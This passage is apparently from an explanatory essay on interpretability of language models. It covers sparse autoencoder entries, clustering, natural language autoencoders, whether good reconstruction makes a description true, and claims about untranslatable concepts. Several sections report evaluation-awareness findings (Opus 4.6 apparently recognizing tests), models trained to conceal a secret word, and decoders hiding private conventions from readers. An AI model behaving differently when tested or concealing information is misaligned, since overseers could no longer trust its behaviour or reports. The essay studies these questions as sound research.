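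Labels can be accurate even for an untrained network, because it still processes the same word in a similar way each time. If an entry responds to "dog", then "the word dog" is a correct label. Heap and colleagues also measured the entropy of each entry's activity over different words, which is low if the entry responds to only a few. The entropy rose in later layers of trained models, but in randomized models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

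Training had therefore changed what the entries responded to, but their label scores didn't reflect this. A correct label may describe a regularity that was in the text before the model was trained. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every such result with a randomized model. Earlier studies of a one-layer language model and of chess-playing models found clear differences between trained and random versions, so the two don't always overlap.

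### Entries that are often active

A rarely active entry gives less information on average than one that is active half the time, even though it gives more when it activates. If an entry is active for one word in a thousand, its activation has a surprisal of 10 bits, compared with 1 bit for an entry that is active half the time. But learning whether the rare entry is active gives an average of 0.01 bits per word, compared with 1 bit for the common one.

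Many sparse autoencoders have entries that are active for 10% to 50% of words, and researchers suspected a flaw in the training method. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Google's Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of these entries from the model's codes and trained a new sparse autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no frequently active entries, whereas removing the directions of an equal number of other entries didn't have this effect. The frequently active entries therefore reflect something in the codes themselves.

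These entries often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions along a single line. Some record how far a word is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. One entry was active for 16% of words, and 98 of the 100 words it affected most began with R. Others have little direct effect on which word the model predicts next, but removing them changes the entropy of its predictions, so they seem to control how confident the model is.

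The meaning of some pairs depends on the text. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's codes towards one entry of a pair, then had another language model judge which entry's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the judge rated 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same passage, and 53 to 80% when they came from other passages. They caution that the pairs could still stand for general properties that are hard to describe. If not, no fixed label for such an entry can be right in every passage.

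### Clusters

Clustering puts each code in exactly one group, which a researcher can then label from the inputs in it. The most common method, k-means, places centres in the space, assigns each code to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its codes, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The clustering is successful if the centres are close to their codes and the labels predict which cluster new inputs fall into. The result is like a dictionary in which only one entry can be active for each code, always with the same strength.

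Clustering is inefficient when codes combine several attributes. Ten topics and ten tones of voice make 100 combinations, which would need 100 clusters. A sparse autoencoder could represent them with 20 entries, activating two at a time. But if one attribute dominates each code, such as the word it belongs to, clusters may work just as well. Many of the entries that Heap and colleagues found in randomized models responded to only one or a few words, and clustering could probably find those too.

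Both methods can miss features that change the code only slightly. In the earlier two-number code with an easy and a hard feature, the best two clusters have their centres at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so cluster membership reflects only the easy feature. A sparse autoencoder with too few entries would have the same problem, because it also minimizes squared error.

### Natural language autoencoders

A text decoder writes its own description of a code, so it isn't limited to a list of labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built text decoders for several Claude models at the AI company Anthropic. Each consists of two adapted copies of the model it describes, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. Training works as follows:

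1. The verbalizer receives a code in place of a word's vector and writes four or five short passages about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only this text and produces a code.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its code closer to the original.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that there is a second copy because nobody knows what a code means, so we can't check a description directly. We can check whether the description is enough to rebuild the code. Success is measured by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the codes. It is 0 for a reconstructor that always produces the average code and 1 for a perfect one.

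Unmodified copies of the model wrote nonsense, so the researchers had Claude read pieces of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained both copies on these guesses. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A KL penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had learned from the guesses.

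The researchers also tested the descriptions without relying on the reconstruction score. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its code at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two codes to the model's own code. The model then switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

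That edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another test, the model had to give an odd number, but its instructions implied a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led to more odd answers, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect, and later confirm, that the training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

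Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used models trained to conceal a secret word, so they had a known answer to check against. They subtracted the original model's codes from those of the trained models. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models.

Individual statements are much less reliable. For text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the text didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports that statements for Opus 4.6 were plausible 64% of the time when they concerned themes, 28% when they named people or things, and 24% when they gave details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to statements that recur over several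 words.

### Does good reconstruction make a description true?

If the verbalizer wrote "chess" for every code about tennis and "tennis" for every code about chess, the reconstructor could learn the swap and rebuild every code as accurately as before. Any reversible change to the descriptions leaves the error the same if the reconstructor undoes it. We could stretch the digit map without changing the decoder's pictures for the same reason. The reconstruction score therefore doesn't favour the ordinary meanings of words, although the initial guesses and the KL penalty do.

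Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying a code from explaining it. Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found early evidence of this gap. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right code from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same codes. Picking one of 1,000 candidates takes only 10 bits of information, and a description of several sentences can contain that much even if most of its statements are false.

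*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much reconstruction quality depends on whether a text decoder's output is true. The researchers trained two text decoders for Qwen2.5-7B and, for one of them, told Claude to make every initial guess false.

| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained at the start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
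| Plausible statements at the start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After training, the two decoders reconstructed almost equally well, but one made about ten times as many plausible statements as the other. Training made the ordinary decoder less truthful. The decoder for Opus 4.6 was far more truthful than either, although its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61.

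This may be partly because the reconstructor needs only a little accurate information. Even when told to make things up, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A decoder whose initial guesses covered only the end of the text reached 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the text in ways that the reconstructor could learn to interpret.

Training removes words that don't help at all. A sentence about destroying Carthage, added to every initial guess, disappeared within 100 training steps. So a phrase that survives training may well carry information, but it isn't necessarily true.

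Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual statements in a text decoder's descriptions by replacing each one with a false alternative and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. In a published decoder for Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific statements. This is a lower limit, because the test often missed information known to be in the code. Rewording the descriptions made little difference, but hiding their main words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction score seems to depend on the general topic.

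In small artificial tests where the right description was known, Dingeto also found private conventions like the swap of chess and tennis. They appeared in all five runs with standard training. A separately trained reconstructor was much less affected by the false wording but still depended on the true statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden signals in their decoders, since translating the descriptions into French or shuffling their parts hardly lowered the score. But a consistent swap of two topics would remain after translation, so this test can't rule out every private convention.

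Evidence for a description therefore has to come from elsewhere, as with the Russian answers, and even that evidence may not support everything in the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to detect whether Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions mentioned testing in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model's output never stated that it was being tested. The descriptions tended to mention testing less often when the prompts were more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the codes distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but a code that recorded artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would show the same pattern, so the evidence doesn't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

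### Distinctions without a human translation

Even a completely truthful text decoder could use only the words that people have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) go further in *Xeno-Interpretability* and suggest that language models may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They call these xeno-representations. The term excludes unfamiliar ideas that people could understand after an explanation.

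One of their arguments is that probes and sparse autoencoders would find mostly familiar concepts even if a model also used many unfamiliar ones. A probe needs labels, and researchers usually judge the entries of a sparse autoencoder by whether they can label them. The argument is a good reason not to treat the concepts found so far as a complete list, but it isn't evidence that untranslatable concepts exist.

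Their other argument is that there can be more yes-or-no properties of a model's codes than descriptions of them. Each property corresponds to the set of codes that have it. If there are infinitely many possible codes, there are uncountably many such sets but only countably many finite descriptions. A real network has a finite number of possible codes, but even 300 codes can form 2³⁰⁰ sets, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and most of these have no short description.

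The same is true of sets of cells on the digit map, but few people would conclude from this that a small autoencoder has alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these sets are arbitrary and play no part in the model's computation. Any distinction that a network does compute has a finite description, because the network's weights specify how to compute it. Counting can't show whether the distinction also has a description that a person could understand.

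They would identify a candidate by looking for a structure that appears reliably across contexts, changes the model's behaviour when researchers intervene on it, and resists a stable description in human terms. They report no experiment that found one, and their examples are hypothetical. In one example, researchers steer a model from "love" towards Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and find a consistent change in its writing that no existing concept describes. A point halfway between the two exists in the space, but as with the points between words in GPT-J, it may have no meaning in the model.

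The closest thing to evidence is an analogy with smell. Pierucci and colleagues cite a learned map of odours that predicts how people perceive smells and how distantly related animals respond to them, although many smells are hard to name. This shows that a position can be useful without having a name. But people can smell the odours on the map, so the map isn't an example of a distinction beyond human understanding.

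Failing to find a label is weak evidence, because a direction may mix several familiar features or the researchers may be looking in the wrong place. For example, the entries that regulate Gemma's confidence are hard to interpret from the words that activate them, but removing them revealed a role that is easy to state.

A candidate would no longer count as untranslatable if someone found an understandable description that predicted both when it was active in new text and what happened when researchers changed it. The general claim that some codes can't be translated is harder to test, because translating a thousand candidates doesn't rule out an untranslatable one elsewhere. It would become much less plausible if true descriptions could replace a model's codes with almost no loss of performance. Text decoders are far from achieving this, but the 20 to 40% of variance they miss may be noise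 or details that don't fit in a short text.

Any such test also needs a standard, set in advance, for an "adequate" translation. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to broken promises, surprising chords and exceptions to legal rules, for which the label "expectation violation" would be only approximate. Most labels for ordinary features are approximate too, so without such a standard, supporters of the proposal could reject any translation.
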